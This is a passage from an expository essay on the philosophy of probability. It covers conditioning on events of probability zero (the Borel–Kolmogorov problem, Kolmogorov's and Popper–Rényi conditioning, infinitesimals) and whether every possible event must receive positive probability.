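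O'Neill adds that the usual links between possibility and probability hold whatever event we condition on. But he defines conditional probability only for events of positive probability, and the links don't automatically hold if we extend the definition to events of probability 0. Suppose a sample space for a coin includes "edge", which is possible but has probability 0, and "vanishes", which the person knows to be false. The axiom of correspondence requires only that W has probability 1, so it would let her become sure that the coin had vanished on learning "edge or vanishes". To prevent this, we have to require separately that W keeps probability 1 given any event that overlaps it.

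### One event, two answers

Densities work well for the instrument, but they can give conflicting answers about a single event. For example, suppose X and Y are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and we learn that X = Y. Densities can then give different probabilities that X is greater than 1/2.

We can picture (X, Y) as a point in a square, with X = Y as the diagonal. One way to approach the diagonal is to suppose that X − Y is within ε of 0, and then let ε shrink to 0. For each ε, this leaves a strip around the diagonal, with constant width except at the corners. Half its area lies where X is greater than 1/2, so the answer tends to 1/2.

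We could instead suppose that Y/X is within ε of 1. Y then differs from X by less than εX, so the possible points form a wedge whose width is proportional to X. Its area is about ε. The part where X is below 1/2 is a similar wedge half as long and half as wide, so its area is about ε/4. The remaining 3/4 of the area lies where X is greater than 1/2, so the answer tends to 3/4.

But X − Y = 0 and Y/X = 1 are true at the same points of the square. This is the Borel–Kolmogorov problem. We can get many more answers by making the width of the region proportional to g(X), where g is any positive continuous function. The conditional density of X is then proportional to g.

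The problem also arises with other distributions. *Probabilistic Programming with Exact Conditions* (2023) takes X and Y to be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. Conditioning on X − Y = 0 gives X a density proportional to e^(−x²), which is highest at 0. Conditioning on X/Y = 1, which describes the same line, gives X a density proportional to |x|e^(−x²), which is 0 at 0 and highest at about ±0.71. *The lion in the attic* (2020) produces "countless" further results for a similar pair by using other equations for the line.

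In the original version, a point is chosen uniformly on a sphere, and we learn that it lies on a certain great circle through the poles. If we treat the circle as the limit of ever thinner slices between lines of longitude, which are widest at the equator, the chance that the point is within 45° of the equator is sin 45°, or about 0.71. If we treat it as the limit of ever thinner bands of constant width, the chance is 1/2, because half the circle lies within 45° of the equator.

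### Kolmogorov's answer: condition on a question

Kolmogorov held that conditional probability "with regard to an isolated hypothesis whose probability equals 0 is inadmissible" (quoted in Saad 2026, *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*). He instead conditioned on a family of events, exactly one of which will happen. We can think of these events as the possible answers to a question, such as "What is the value of Z?".

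The method assigns a probability P(A | Z = z) to every answer z at once. These probabilities have to satisfy one requirement for every set B of answers, provided that B has an ordinary probability:

P(A and Z is in B) = ∫_B P(A | Z = z) dP(z)

The right-hand side adds up the conditional probabilities over the answers in B, weighted by how probable those answers are. If B contains every answer, the requirement is that a person's present credence in A equals the average of the credences she might have after learning Z.

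In the square, let Z be the ratio Y/X and let A be "X is greater than 1/2". The conditional probability of A is 3/4 for every ratio up to 1. It is 1 − r²/4 for a ratio r between 1 and 2, and 0 for ratios above 2, because Y can't be more than 1. The ratio is at most 1 with probability 1/2, so those ratios contribute 3/8 to the average conditional probability. The ratios between 1 and 2 contribute another 1/8, which brings the average to 1/2, the probability of A before we learn the ratio.

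If Z is the difference X − Y, the conditional probability of A is 1/2 when the difference is 0. It takes other values for other differences, and these also average to 1/2. So 1/2 and 3/4 are both correct, each within a different family. Yan and colleagues use this to defend Bayesian statistics against the charge that conditional densities are ill-defined. A statistician who records a reading of 2 knows which variable she measured, so she has already chosen the family.

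Two people who seem to learn the same fact may be right to end up with different credences. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2018) reports Borel's view that we must explain how the measurement will be carried out. The procedure determines a family of events. If one person's instrument displays differences and another's displays ratios, and both round slightly, one learns that the point is in a strip and the other that it is in a wedge. They have different evidence, so their credences should differ. This dependence on the procedure is harder to defend if both instruments are exact.

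In *Conditional Probabilities*, Easwaran gives a more general reason to accept Kolmogorov's method. He surveys how people use conditional probabilities to update credences, test hypotheses and choose actions, and finds that the conditions always form a family of which exactly one member is true. On this view, the family that Kolmogorov's method requires is already present in each of these uses.

But suppose someone asks "Is X equal to Y?" and the answer is yes. The family now has two members, "yes" and "no", and "yes" has probability 0. Since "yes" contributes nothing to any average, any probabilities conditional on it will satisfy the requirement.

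The same gap exists for each single answer in a continuous family. Yan and colleagues give the example of a waiting time Y, perhaps for a bus, that depends on an unknown rate. They replace the correct credences about the rate given Y = 42 with arbitrary ones. Kolmogorov's requirement still holds, because Y = 42 has probability 0 and every average stays the same. Strictly speaking, the requirement therefore doesn't determine what to believe after a reading of exactly 2. In the normal example, only one solution varies continuously with the reading, and statisticians use that one. Saad thinks the arbitrariness is harmless because any two solutions agree for almost every answer. That agreement is enough to judge a method over many readings, but a person who has just read 2 also has to assume continuity.

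Some families don't have a sensible solution. Let X be uniform between 0 and 1, and group two numbers together if their decimal expansions agree from some digit onwards. Each group is countable, so it has probability 0. When we learn which group X belongs to, Kolmogorov's requirement almost always leaves X uniform over the whole interval, so that group still has probability 0. *The origins and legacy of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* discusses a result of this kind and concludes that it makes more sense to follow Borel and reject the question.

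### Popper and Rényi: start with conditional probabilities

The philosopher Karl Popper and the mathematician Alfréd Rényi both proposed taking conditional probability as basic instead of defining it by a ratio. A function C(a, b), the probability of a given b, is a Popper function if it satisfies four axioms, which Brickhill and Horsten state as follows:

1. C(a, a) = 1.
2. If C(not-a, a) is not 1, then the probabilities given a obey the ordinary rules, with finite additivity.
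3. C(a and b, d) = C(a, d) × C(b, a and d).
4. If C(a, b) = C(b, a) = 1, then C(d, a) = C(d, b) for every d.

The ordinary probability of a is its probability given a logical truth. If C(not-a, a), the probability of not-a given a, is 1, then a counts as impossible, and everything has probability 1 given a.

In Rényi's version, as Halpern presents it in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, we may condition only on events in a specified collection, which excludes the empty set (the impossible event). For each allowed condition U, P(U | U) = 1 and the probabilities of disjoint events given U add up. If V lies inside X, X lies inside U, and both X and U are allowed conditions, then P(V | U) = P(V | X) × P(X | U).

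Under these rules, a person can learn that a dart has hit the middle line. Let L be the line and T its top half. By the product rule, P(T) = P(T | L) × P(L), or 0 = P(T | L) × 0. This holds for any value of P(T | L), so her ordinary probabilities don't determine it. She can set it to 1/2, as most people would, but 0.9 would also satisfy the axioms.

The rules do connect conditional probabilities with one another. If she gives the top half probability 1/2 given the line, and the top quarter probability 1/2 given the top half, then she must give the top quarter probability 1/4 given the line. Halpern also describes a fair lottery over all the whole numbers, in which every number has probability 0 but, given any set of n numbers, each member has probability 1/n. Like Vovk's measure, this lottery violates countable additivity.

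A person with a Popper function has to choose one answer for X = Y, because "X − Y = 0" and "Y/X = 1" are the same event, and conditioning on either must give the same probabilities.

Suppose that when she learns that the point lies on a particular great circle of the sphere, her credences become uniform along that circle. If the circle runs through the poles, her credence that the point is within 45° of the equator will then be 1/2. But this region covers about 71% of the sphere, so her credence is 0.71 before she learns anything. She can therefore be sure that learning which circle through the poles the point lies on will lower her credence to 1/2, and it is hard to see why she should not lower it now.

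She could avoid this by giving more weight to the parts of each circle nearer the equator. But any two opposite points on the sphere could serve as the poles, and a great circle passes through infinitely many such pairs. Each pair requires a different weighting, and she can give the circle only one. Kolmogorov's method avoids this conflict because it lets the conditional probability depend on which family of circles the question is about. The sphere seems to me a stronger argument for this dependence than the square, where changing the answer for a single line would leave every average the same.

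### Limits of shrinking events

A more direct method, suggested by the strips and wedges, defines P(A | E) as the limit of P(A | Eₙ) for a sequence of events Eₙ that have positive probability and shrink to E. The physicist Edwin Jaynes recommended this, and in 2021 Jules Jacobs built it into a language for probabilistic programs, which draw random values and then condition on observations. The programmer has to specify the shrinking events, and this choice resolves the ambiguity in the Borel–Kolmogorov problem.

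Saad proves that no countably additive probability measure can agree with these limits for every event, because it would have to give E itself both probability 0 and probability 1. Since E had probability 0 before we learned it, P(E | Eₙ) is 0 for every n, so its limit is 0. But each Eₖ has probability 1 in the limit, because Eₙ lies inside Eₖ once n is at least k. By countable additivity, the overlap of all the Eₖ, which is E, must then have probability 1 too.

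This is less serious than it sounds. The uniform distribution along the square's diagonal matches the limits of the strips for ordinary events such as "X is greater than 1/2". The two differ for "X = Y", where the limit is plainly wrong. We can keep the method if we use limits only for well-behaved events. Saad accepts that limits have a sound interpretation when the conditions are all values of one observed variable.

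The method runs into more trouble when they aren't. Saad analyses an example from Jacobs in which a program draws a person's height and weight and then tosses a fair coin. Depending on the coin, it records either a noisy height of 2 metres or a noisy weight of 90 kilograms. The problem is to find the probability that height was measured, given the condition "height was measured and the reading was 2, or weight was measured and the reading was 90".

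Many programming languages would compare densities. If we treat the spreads in the program as standard deviations, the density of the height reading is about 0.66 per metre, and the density of the weight reading is about 0.0106 per kilogram. This gives height a probability of about 98%. Changing only the unit of height to centimetres lowers the density of the height reading to 0.0066 and the probability to 38%.

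With shrinking intervals, the user has to choose how wide the interval for height is compared with the one for weight. The answer then depends on these relative widths but not on the units. Saad regards the widths as arbitrary, but they wouldn't be if they matched the precision of real instruments. With scales accurate to a kilogram and a ruler accurate to a centimetre, the condition would have positive probability and the answer would be about 38%.

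Saad's deeper objection is that the condition isn't an answer to any single question, because no variable has such conditions as its values. Two different values of one variable can't both be correct, but two different conditions of this kind can both be true. If weight was measured and the reading was 90 kilograms, this condition is true, and so is the same condition for a height of 1 metre and a weight of 90 kilograms.

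Saad therefore returns to Kolmogorov's approach and requires each program to specify which variable it observes. Suppose X is normal with mean 0 and we learn that X² = 4. X must be 2 or −2, and by symmetry each has probability 1/2. Carelessly mixing densities and probabilities gives each value a "probability" of 2. Saad's rule gives 1/2 because it requires the conditional probabilities to form a proper distribution over the outcomes where X² is 4.

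### Popper functions and infinitesimals

A defender of regularity could avoid 0/0 by giving every possible event a positive probability, using infinitesimals where necessary. The ratio formula then works for every possible condition. If the middle line has infinitesimal probability ε and its top half has probability ε/2, the probability of the top half given the line is 1/2.

The philosopher Vann McGee proved in 1994 that rounding the conditional probabilities in any assignment of infinitesimal probabilities to the nearest real number gives a Popper function, and that every Popper function can be produced this way. He concluded that the infinitesimal approach and Popper's amount to "the same thing". Brickhill and Horsten prove a similar result for one particular theory of infinitesimal probability, and take it as reassurance that someone who trusts one approach can't be badly mistaken in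 using the other.

Halpern proves a version of McGee's theorem but disputes the conclusion, because different infinitesimal assignments can produce the same Popper function. Suppose there are only two possible worlds. One assignment gives them probabilities 1/2 + ε and 1/2 − ε, and another gives each exactly 1/2. After rounding, both give each world probability 1/2, and all their conditional probabilities also agree.

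But they lead to different choices. On the first assignment, a person prefers winning $1 in the first world to winning $1 in the second, but any ordinary increase in the second prize reverses her preference, as with the bets on the die. On the second assignment, she is indifferent between the two $1 bets. No Popper function can represent the first pattern of preferences, although a ranked list of probability measures can. The two approaches are therefore equivalent for someone who only wants to know, up to infinitesimal differences, what to believe after learning something, but not for someone who also wants to break ties between bets.

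### Must every possibility have a positive probability to be learned?

In 1980 David Lewis argued for regularity from the fact that 0/0 is undefined. He wanted to assume that "it makes sense to conditionalize on any but the empty proposition". On the ratio formula, that is true only if every proposition except the empty one has positive probability. As Easwaran sets out the reasoning, any possible proposition can be learned, and a rational person learns by conditionalizing. Conditional probability is a ratio, which is undefined when the condition has probability 0. Learning can't leave a rational person with no credences, so no possible proposition has probability 0.

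Easwaran rejects the claim that conditional probability is a ratio. It only has to satisfy P(A | B) × P(B) = P(A ∩ B), which it can do even when P(B) is 0. Popper, Rényi and Kolmogorov all provide conditional probabilities that satisfy this equation. Easwaran concludes that Lewis's argument shows at most that there should be some coherent way to update on any possible information. This seems right, although the sphere example shows that such a way is not easy to find if the person isn't allowed to consider which question the information answers.

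Lewis also argued that someone who gave a possible proposition probability 0 "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". If P(A) = 0 and P(B) is positive, then P(A ∩ B) = 0 and therefore P(A | B) = 0, so no evidence of positive probability can raise that person's credence in A.

Evidence that had probability 0 can raise a credence of 0 and lower a credence of 1. Before the dart lands, a person gives probability 0 to its hitting the top half of the middle line. If she then learns that it hit the line, her credence that it hit the top half rises to 1/2, and her credence that it missed the line falls from 1 to 0.

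Easwaran therefore poses a dilemma for Lewis. If propositions of probability 0 can be evidence, then a credence of 0 can rise, and the person who has it isn't stubborn. If they can't be evidence, perhaps because nobody can observe anything with infinite precision, then it isn't stubborn to keep giving them low credence when learning other things.

Easwaran adds that replacing 0 with an infinitesimal doesn't solve this problem. Suppose A has an infinitesimal probability ε and B has an ordinary positive probability, such as 1/1,000. Then P(A | B) is at most 1,000ε, which is still infinitesimal. A person who starts with an infinitesimal credence in A can come to believe A only by learning something whose probability was also infinitesimal, just as someone who starts at 0 would have to learn something whose probability was 0.

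### Is the coin exactly fair?

The second half of Easwaran's dilemma is open to doubt, because ordinary evidence sometimes seems to support a hypothesis of probability 0. Suppose a person doesn't know a coin's bias (its chance of landing heads), and her credences about it are uniform between 0 and 1. She therefore gives probability 0 to the hypothesis that the bias is exactly 1/2. She then tosses the coin 100 times and gets 50 heads.

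On her prior, every number of heads from 0 to 100 has probability 1/101. Her evidence therefore has positive probability, and her credence that the bias is exactly 1/2 stays at 0, as it would after a million tosses, whatever the results.

Now suppose someone else starts with a credence of 1/2 that the bias is exactly 1/2, and spreads the rest uniformly. If the coin is exactly fair, 50 heads in 100 tosses has a probability of about 0.0796. If it isn't, the probability is 1/101, or about 0.0099. Since the two hypotheses started out equal, the new credence that the coin is exactly fair is

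0.0796 / (0.0796 + 0.0099) ≈ 0.89.

With 60 heads it would have been about 0.52, and with 65 heads about 0.08. This person's probability can rise or fall with the evidence, while the first person's stays the same whatever the evidence.

The first person still learns from the tosses. Her credence that the bias is within 0.01 of 1/2 rises from 0.02 to about 0.16, and with enough evenly split tosses it would approach 1. But the tosses barely favour a bias of exactly 1/2 over values close to it. The observed sequence is only about two parts in ten billion less probable if the bias is 0.500001. The two people disagree about exact fairness because only one of them gave it a positive probability before the tosses.

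If someone has a theory that the coin should be perfectly symmetrical, tossing it can never confirm that theory under a uniform prior. That may be a good reason to give a bias of exactly 0.5 a positive prior, but it is a reason to be open-minded only about that value. Someone who does so still gives probability 0 to a bias of exactly 0.51, and nobody would call that stubborn without some reason to take 0.51 seriously.

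An infinitesimal prior doesn't help here either. If the credence in exact fairness starts at ε, 50 heads in 100 tosses raises it to only about 8ε, and it stays infinitesimal after any finite number of tosses. Someone who learned every result in an endless series, and found that the long-run proportion of heads was 1/2, could become sure that the coin was exactly fair, even if she started with a uniform prior. But each endless sequence had probability 0 on that prior, so she would again have learned something of probability 0.

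### Learning something that seemed impossible

When a person learns that the dart hit the middle line, she doesn't have to give up anything she believed about darts or boards, because the line was already in her possibility space W. But if she was convinced that a coin couldn't balance on its edge and then sees it do so, she has to give up that belief.

"Edge" was still in her W, because W depends on what she knew, and her belief was false. But if we define possibility by what she fully believed, "edge" was impossible for her, and conditioning on it doesn't help. In O'Neill's framework, no outcome would be left, so every event would be impossible. With a Popper function that treats "edge" as impossible, every event would have probability 1, including both "heads" and "not heads".

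She has to give up some of her old beliefs before she can accept the new one. Perhaps the coin is thicker than she thought, or the table is sticky, or she is mistaken about what she sees. Easwaran suggests handling a case like this with a theory of belief revision instead of conditionalization. The best-known such theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. In AGM, if new information is consistent with what a person believes, she adds it and draws the consequences. If it isn't, she first removes enough of her beliefs that it no longer conflicts with the rest, keeping as many as she reasonably can. The theory doesn't determine which beliefs to remove, so she also needs some ranking of how firmly she holds them.

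The two kinds of learning can look alike in a formal model. Makinson uses AGM to clarify the options for extending conditional probability beyond the ratio formula, and a Popper function can give probabilities conditional on things a person is convinced are false, as long as it doesn't treat them as impossible. Halpern describes someone with a series of hypotheses about how the world works, who discards the first when she observes an event to which it gave probability 0, and then relies on the next. This is a good description of a person who sees a coin balance on its edge, but someone who learns exactly where a dart has landed would be wrong to discard her hypothesis, because it gave every point on the board probability 0 and she would have had to discard it wherever the dart landed.

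## Is a possible event of probability zero more credible than an impossible one?

Before a dart lands, a person gives probability 0 to its hitting the middle line, and also to its both hitting and missing the line. Yet she is surely more confident that it will hit the line than that it will do both. If credence measures confidence, it seems she should have a higher credence in the hit than in the contradiction.

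Easwaran suspects that this thought is the real motive of most people who defend regularity, although few of them spell it out. As an argument, it runs:

1. A possible event is more likely, for a given person, than a contradiction.
2. If p is more likely than q for a rational person, her credence in p is higher than her credence in q.
3. Her credence in a contradiction is 0.
4. Therefore, her credence in any possible event is above 0.

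The same reasoning applies to probability 1. Timothy Williamson writes that for people who treat probability as degree of belief, probability 1 is "the highest possible degree of belief, which presumably is absolute certainty". But the person with the dart gives probability 1 both to "it misses the line" and to "it hits or misses the line", and she is certain only of the second.

Easwaran accepts the first premise and rejects the second. A full description of someone's credences includes her probabilities, the outcomes she regards as possible, the events she has credences in, and perhaps her conditional probabilities. Easwaran calls it a "numerical fallacy" to assume that an event's probability alone must settle every question about how likely the event is for her. Judging the free bet on the middle line only by its expected value involves the same assumption. The expected value was zero,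 but the possible outcomes still gave a reason to refuse the bet.

### Two ways to rank events

If the number isn't enough, we need some other account of when p is more likely than q. Easwaran suggests two.

On the first, p ranks above q exactly when P(p | p or q) is greater than P(q | p or q), that is, when she would think p more likely than q if she learned that at least one of them was true. This requires conditional probabilities that are defined even when the condition has probability 0, such as Popper's. If q is impossible and p is possible, then given "p or q", p has probability 1 and q has probability 0, so p ranks higher.

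This rule can also compare two possible events of probability 0. Pruss's *The Impossibility of Generating Comparative Probabilities from Primitive Conditional Probabilities* gives the example of a uniform spinner that might stop at an exact multiple of 5° or an exact multiple of 8°. The circle has 72 multiples of 5° and 45 multiples of 8°. Given that the spinner stopped at one or the other, a multiple of 5° is 1.6 times as probable as a multiple of 8°.

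On Easwaran's second account, p ranks above q exactly when P(p) is greater than P(q) or p includes every outcome in q and at least one more. The impossible event is the empty set, which has no outcomes, so every possible event ranks above it. This rule doesn't use conditional probabilities, but it can't compare the two spinner events, because neither contains the other.

The first rule has a less obvious defect, which appears when it compares "the dart misses the line" with "the dart hits or misses the line". At least one of these must be true, so learning that changes neither probability, and both are 1. The rule therefore separates probability 0 from impossibility but doesn't separate probability 1 from certainty. Pruss uses a similar example to object that if p is more likely than q, then not-q should be more likely than not-p.

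The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed a comparison that avoids this. An event p ranks above an event q if, given that exactly one of them is true, it is more likely to be p. Exactly one of the two statements about the dart is true only if the dart hits the line. In that case the true one is "it hits or misses", so it ranks higher.

### Half an interval and one more point

Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to all these rules, and so to the programme shared by de Finetti, Hájek and Easwaran, who want to keep credences as real numbers and still rank every possible event above the impossible one.

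Suppose a number X is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Thong compares two events of probability 0.1. In one, X is at least 0.1 but below 0.2. In the other, X is from 0.8 to 0.9 inclusive. If we add 0.2 to the first event, the two intervals match exactly, and someone who thinks the draw is fair should find them equally likely. But adding a possible point should make an event more likely. So without 0.2, the first event should rank below the second, but it doesn't under any of the three rules.

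An even simpler case uses the two halves of the interval, excluding 0 and 1. "X is below 1/2" and "X is above 1/2" are mirror images, so they seem equally likely. "X is at most 1/2" strictly contains "X is below 1/2", so it should be more likely than either. But "at most 1/2" and "above 1/2" both have probability 1/2, and neither contains the other. Conditioning on exactly one of them being true leaves each at 1/2, because that is already certain.

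The table shows whether each rule ranks the first event above the second.

| First event | Second event | Likelier given that either is true | Higher probability or strict containment | De Finetti's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any possible event | The impossible event | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple of 5° | Multiple of 8° | Yes | No | Yes |
| X is at most 1/2 | X is below 1/2 | No | Yes | Yes |
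| X is at most 1/2 | X is above 1/2 | No | No | No |

Thong concludes that Easwaran's attack on the "what 0 means" argument fails, because both replacements for the argument's second premise are false. That conclusion is too strong; Easwaran can reject the premise without a complete rule to replace it. In Thong's own example, one event is more likely than another even though both have the same real-valued credence, which the premise rules out. A defender of the premise has to say that the credences should not have been real numbers.

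Thong mentions that Easwaran could avoid the problem by keeping only one direction of each rule. For instance, p is more likely than q if p strictly contains q, but p may also be more likely for some other reason. Possible events still rank above the impossible one, and the rule leaves open how the two halves of the interval compare. The drawback is that a person's probabilities and possibilities no longer determine all her comparisons.

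### Are the two halves really equally likely?

The counterexample assumes that "below 1/2" and "above 1/2" are equally likely. One could instead hold that they are incomparable, meaning that neither is more likely than the other and they aren't equally likely either. Easwaran replies this way to a related argument of Williamson's about coin tosses. Easwaran holds that we can tell by intuition only that neither event is more probable, and that we can't reliably distinguish this from their being equally probable. If the two halves are incomparable, adding the midpoint to one need not make it more likely than the other.

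Pruss shows how much this reply commits us to denying. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and separately throws a dart. "Heads, or the dart hits the exact centre" strictly contains "heads", so it is more likely. If heads and tails were equally likely, it would also be more likely than tails. But de Finetti's rule doesn't rank it above tails, for the same reason as with the two halves. To keep the rule, we have to deny that heads and tails are equally likely. Pruss finds it highly implausible that there are no fair coins, dice or lotteries.

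A defender can answer that a coin is fair if heads and tails have the same probability, which they still do. But this definition leaves out part of what people ordinarily think about fair coins. Someone who thinks a coin is fair doesn't find heads and tails hard to compare. She would willingly exchange a bet on one for a bet on the other, and she would see the chance of a bullseye as a small extra.

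We could also count unranked events as equally likely and give up transitivity. "At most 1/2" would then tie with "above 1/2", and "above 1/2" with "below 1/2", but "at most 1/2" would still be more likely than "below 1/2". People accept something like this for shades of colour. Two shades can look different from each other although each looks the same as a third, because its difference from the third is too small to notice. But she does notice the midpoint when she compares "at most 1/2" with "below 1/2", so it is hard to see why it shouldn't count when she compares "at most 1/2" with "above 1/2".

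### Why a better rule won't help

Thong leaves open whether some fourth rule might succeed. Pruss proves that no rule can succeed if it uses only conditional probabilities and relations between sets, such as containment. If we reshuffle the outcomes in a way that leaves all the conditional probabilities unchanged, such a rule must rank the reshuffled events as it ranked the originals.

Suppose the conditional probabilities treat any event and a rotated copy of it alike. Pruss's reshuffle splits the spinner's circle into a first half, from 0° up to but not including 180°, and a second half, from 180° up to but not including 360°. In the first half, the point at 0° moves forward by a fixed angle, the point that was there moves forward by the same angle, and so on without end. A step that would pass the end of the half continues from its start. The angle is chosen so that the chain never returns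 to a place it has visited, which leaves only 0° empty. In the second half, a similar chain runs backwards and pushes out the point at 180°, which moves to the empty place at 0°.

Each point has moved by one of a few fixed rotations, so the conditional probabilities haven't changed. But the first half has lost an endpoint and the second half has gained one. If we turn the whole circle by 180°, the first half becomes the lower semicircle without its ends, and the second half becomes the upper semicircle with both ends.

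Suppose a rule ranked the first half at least as likely as the second. After the reshuffle and the turn, it would also have to rank the lower semicircle without its endpoints at least as likely as the upper semicircle with both endpoints. But the upper semicircle with both endpoints strictly contains the original first half, and the original second half strictly contains the lower semicircle without its endpoints. If an event is more likely than any event it strictly contains, and the ranking is transitive, the upper set must be more likely than the lower one, which is a contradiction. The same argument works with the halves exchanged, so the rule can't compare the two halves.

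*Not staying regular?* (Thong 2025) reaches a related result for a lottery over the whole numbers. It assumes that a rational person could have either of two different orderings of the events. On that assumption, real-valued credences and set relations can't together settle every comparison, at least if conditional credences guide comparisons as Easwaran's first rule requires.

### Comparisons without numbers

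We could instead take "at least as likely as" as basic rather than derive it from probabilities. In *Fair Infinite Lotteries, Qualitative Probability, and Regularity*, DiBella (2022) constructs such an ordering for events made up of finitely many intervals and points. Events with a greater total length rank higher. If the lengths are equal, the event with the higher score ranks higher. Each interval with both ends adds 1 to the score, each point missing from an interval subtracts 1, and each separate point adds 1. "At most 1/2" is the interval from 0 to 1/2 without the point 0, so it scores 0. "Above 1/2" and "below 1/2" each lack both ends, so they score −1. These two events are therefore equally likely, and adding the midpoint to "below 1/2" makes it the more likely of the two, as it should.

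This ordering is transitive, treats all points alike and ranks every possible event above the impossible one. It doesn't conflict with Pruss's proof, because it uses the geometry of the line, which reshuffling the points doesn't preserve.

But DiBella also proves that any such ordering violates monotone continuity, the counterpart of countable additivity for comparisons of likelihood. This principle applies to an infinite sequence of events in which each event contains the one before. If an event B is at least as likely as every event in the sequence, then B must also be at least as likely as their union.

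Let the draw now include 0 and 1, and let B be "X is strictly between 0 and 1". Let Aₙ be "X is at least 0 but below 1 − 1/2ⁿ". Replacing the point 0 in Aₙ with the point 1 − 1/2ⁿ gives an equally likely event, because all points are equally likely. This new event lies inside B, so B is at least as likely as every Aₙ. The union of the Aₙ is "X is at least 0 but below 1", which is B with the point 0 added. If a possible point is more likely than an impossible event, the union is more likely than B, so monotone continuity fails. DiBella extends the proof to fair lotteries over any infinite set.

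Many philosophers reject fair lotteries over the whole numbers because they violate countable additivity. DiBella argues that these philosophers should also accept monotone continuity, and so reject the uniform distribution on an interval. They could avoid this by giving up the comparative form of regularity, or by giving up only monotone continuity, which seems the smallest loss. As n grows, B's advantage in length over Aₙ shrinks to 0, and in the limit a single point can decide the comparison. Countable additivity applies to numerical probabilities, which a single point doesn't change, so someone can accept it without accepting a similar rule for comparisons that distinguish between events of equal probability.

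DiBella also argues directly that no one is required to be at least as confident in an impossible event as in a possible one. Suppose someone should be at least as confident in a contradiction as in "the dart hits the line". Then they should be at least as confident that the dart misses the line as that it hits or misses. They should be certain that it hits or misses, and DiBella takes it to be true almost by definition that anyone who should be certain of one claim, and at least as confident in a second, should be certain of the second too. So they should be certain that the dart misses. But for DiBella, a hit is possible for someone only if they needn't be certain of a miss, so the hit would not be possible for them, contrary to the assumption.

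The weak point is the step from confidence to certainty. Someone could hold that confidence is nothing more than what the probability measures, and that certainty is a separate attitude. She would then be equally confident of "it misses" and "it hits or misses", but certain only of the second. Pruss mentions a blunter option, which is to deny that a contradiction is less likely than the spinner's stopping at one exact point. If certainty is a separate attitude, denying this need not erase the difference between the possible and the impossible.

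### Serious possibility, certainty and belief

Isaac Levi drew that distinction with a fair coin that someone tosses until it lands heads. Endless heads and endless tails both have probability 0, but only endless heads is impossible, since the tossing stops at the first heads. Levi counts endless tails as a "serious possibility" for a person who is certain only of the tossing procedure, because nothing she is certain of excludes it.

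Levi describes a person's state of belief in two parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Imprecise Probabilities* explains. One part is a body of sentences she is committed to regarding as certainly true. These sentences determine what is seriously possible for her, and her probabilities apply to those possibilities.

Two people can therefore agree on every probability and still disagree about what is possible. Suppose a second person is certain that the coin will land heads sooner or later. Both people give a probability of 1/2ⁿ to the first head coming on toss n, and 0 to endless tails. If someone offers them a bet that is free to enter but loses them a dollar if heads never comes, only the first person has a reason to refuse.

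Probability 1 is thus compatible with doubt, and ordinary belief can be compatible with more doubt. Easwaran thinks people often believe things that are false in some of the outcomes they leave open. Someone who parked her car an hour ago may believe it is still there, although she gives theft a probability of one in ten thousand. She isn't certain that the car is there, and she gives it a probability below 1, but few people would deny that she believes it.

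If belief requires less than certainty, a person can believe that a dart will miss the middle line while counting a hit as possible. She may even believe of each point on the board that the dart will miss that point, although she is certain that the dart will hit one of them. Similarly, an author can believe every statement in her book but expect one of them to be wrong.

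## Why can't ordinary probabilities give every possible event a positive value?

If every possible event had a positive probability, probability alone would distinguish "it misses the line" from "it hits or misses the line", without a separate notion of certainty. Defenders of regularity hope for this, but the counting argument about disjoint events shows that real-valued probabilities can't give every possible event on a dart board a positive value. The argument assumes that single points count as events, and it relies on a feature of the real numbers that larger number systems lack.

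### Which possibilities?

In *Staying Regular?*, Hájek treats regularity as the template "if X is possible, then the probability of X is positive", which gives a different principle for each sense of "possible". Shimony, Kemeny and Carnap defended the principle for logical possibility, but Hájek thinks that version is untenable. No law of logic excludes "Clinton is the number 17", but anyone who understands the sentence can know that it is false and may give it credence 0. The probability axioms aren't laws of logic either, so logical regularity would require a person to give positive credence to their being false.

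A defender could widen "logical" to cover everything we can know without evidence, as Tang reports that Anthony Appiah did. This accounts for the example of Clinton and the number 17.

Lewis used metaphysical possibility and applied the principle to the credences a person has before she gets any evidence. It is metaphysically possible that nothing thinks, but Hájek objects that a positive credence in this seems irrational, since whoever has a credence is a thinking thing. Tang adds that the metaphysical version is too lenient in other cases. If water is necessarily H₂O, as many philosophers believe, the principle allows someone to be certain of it before anyone has done any chemistry.

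Hájek finds the principle that every possible event has positive probability most promising when "possible" means doxastically possible, which depends on what a person believes or is certain of. But he argues that this version fails too, because a person can regard every point on a dart board as a live possibility, and ordinary probabilities can't give every point a positive value.

The mathematics is the same for all these versions. We take a set of outcomes that are all possible in the chosen sense, so a measure is regular if it assigns probability 0 only to the empty set.

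### Which sets count as events?

If the outcomes are the counting numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can give them the weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and add up the weights of a set's members to get its probability. This measure is regular, and it gives every set of counting numbers a probability.

*History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* proves that no real-valued measure on an infinite sample space can be uniform, regular (positive for every possible event) and defined for single outcomes. So if a real-valued measure gives every outcome in such a space a positive probability, those probabilities have to be unequal.

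Now let X be a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Suppose the only events are the empty set and finite unions of half-open intervals, which include their left end but not their right. The complement of each event is also an event. Every non-empty event contains an interval of positive length, so length is a regular measure on these events. It is also uniform, which the measure on the counting numbers couldn't be.

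But "X is exactly 1/2" is not an event here. If we count single points as events, each has length 0 and regularity fails. No other real-valued probability measure can give every point a positive value either, because there are uncountably many points.

Hájek thinks that giving a possibility no probability at all violates regularity, just as giving it probability 0 does. On this view, someone who regards each point as possible can't save regularity by having no credence in it. A defender of regularity who accepts this needs a "total" measure, one that covers every subset of the sample space. Mancosu and Massas (2023), in *Totality, Regularity, and Cardinality in Probability Theory*, treat totality and regularity as separate requirements, so that a measure violates regularity only if it gives a non-empty event the value 0. One can then ask which collections of events make regularity fail.

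### Kelley's criterion

A collection of events is an algebra if it contains the complement of each member and the union of any two members. Kelley (1959), in *Measures on Boolean Algebras*, found a necessary and sufficient condition for an algebra to carry a regular, finitely additive, real-valued measure. Kelley calls such a measure "strictly positive".

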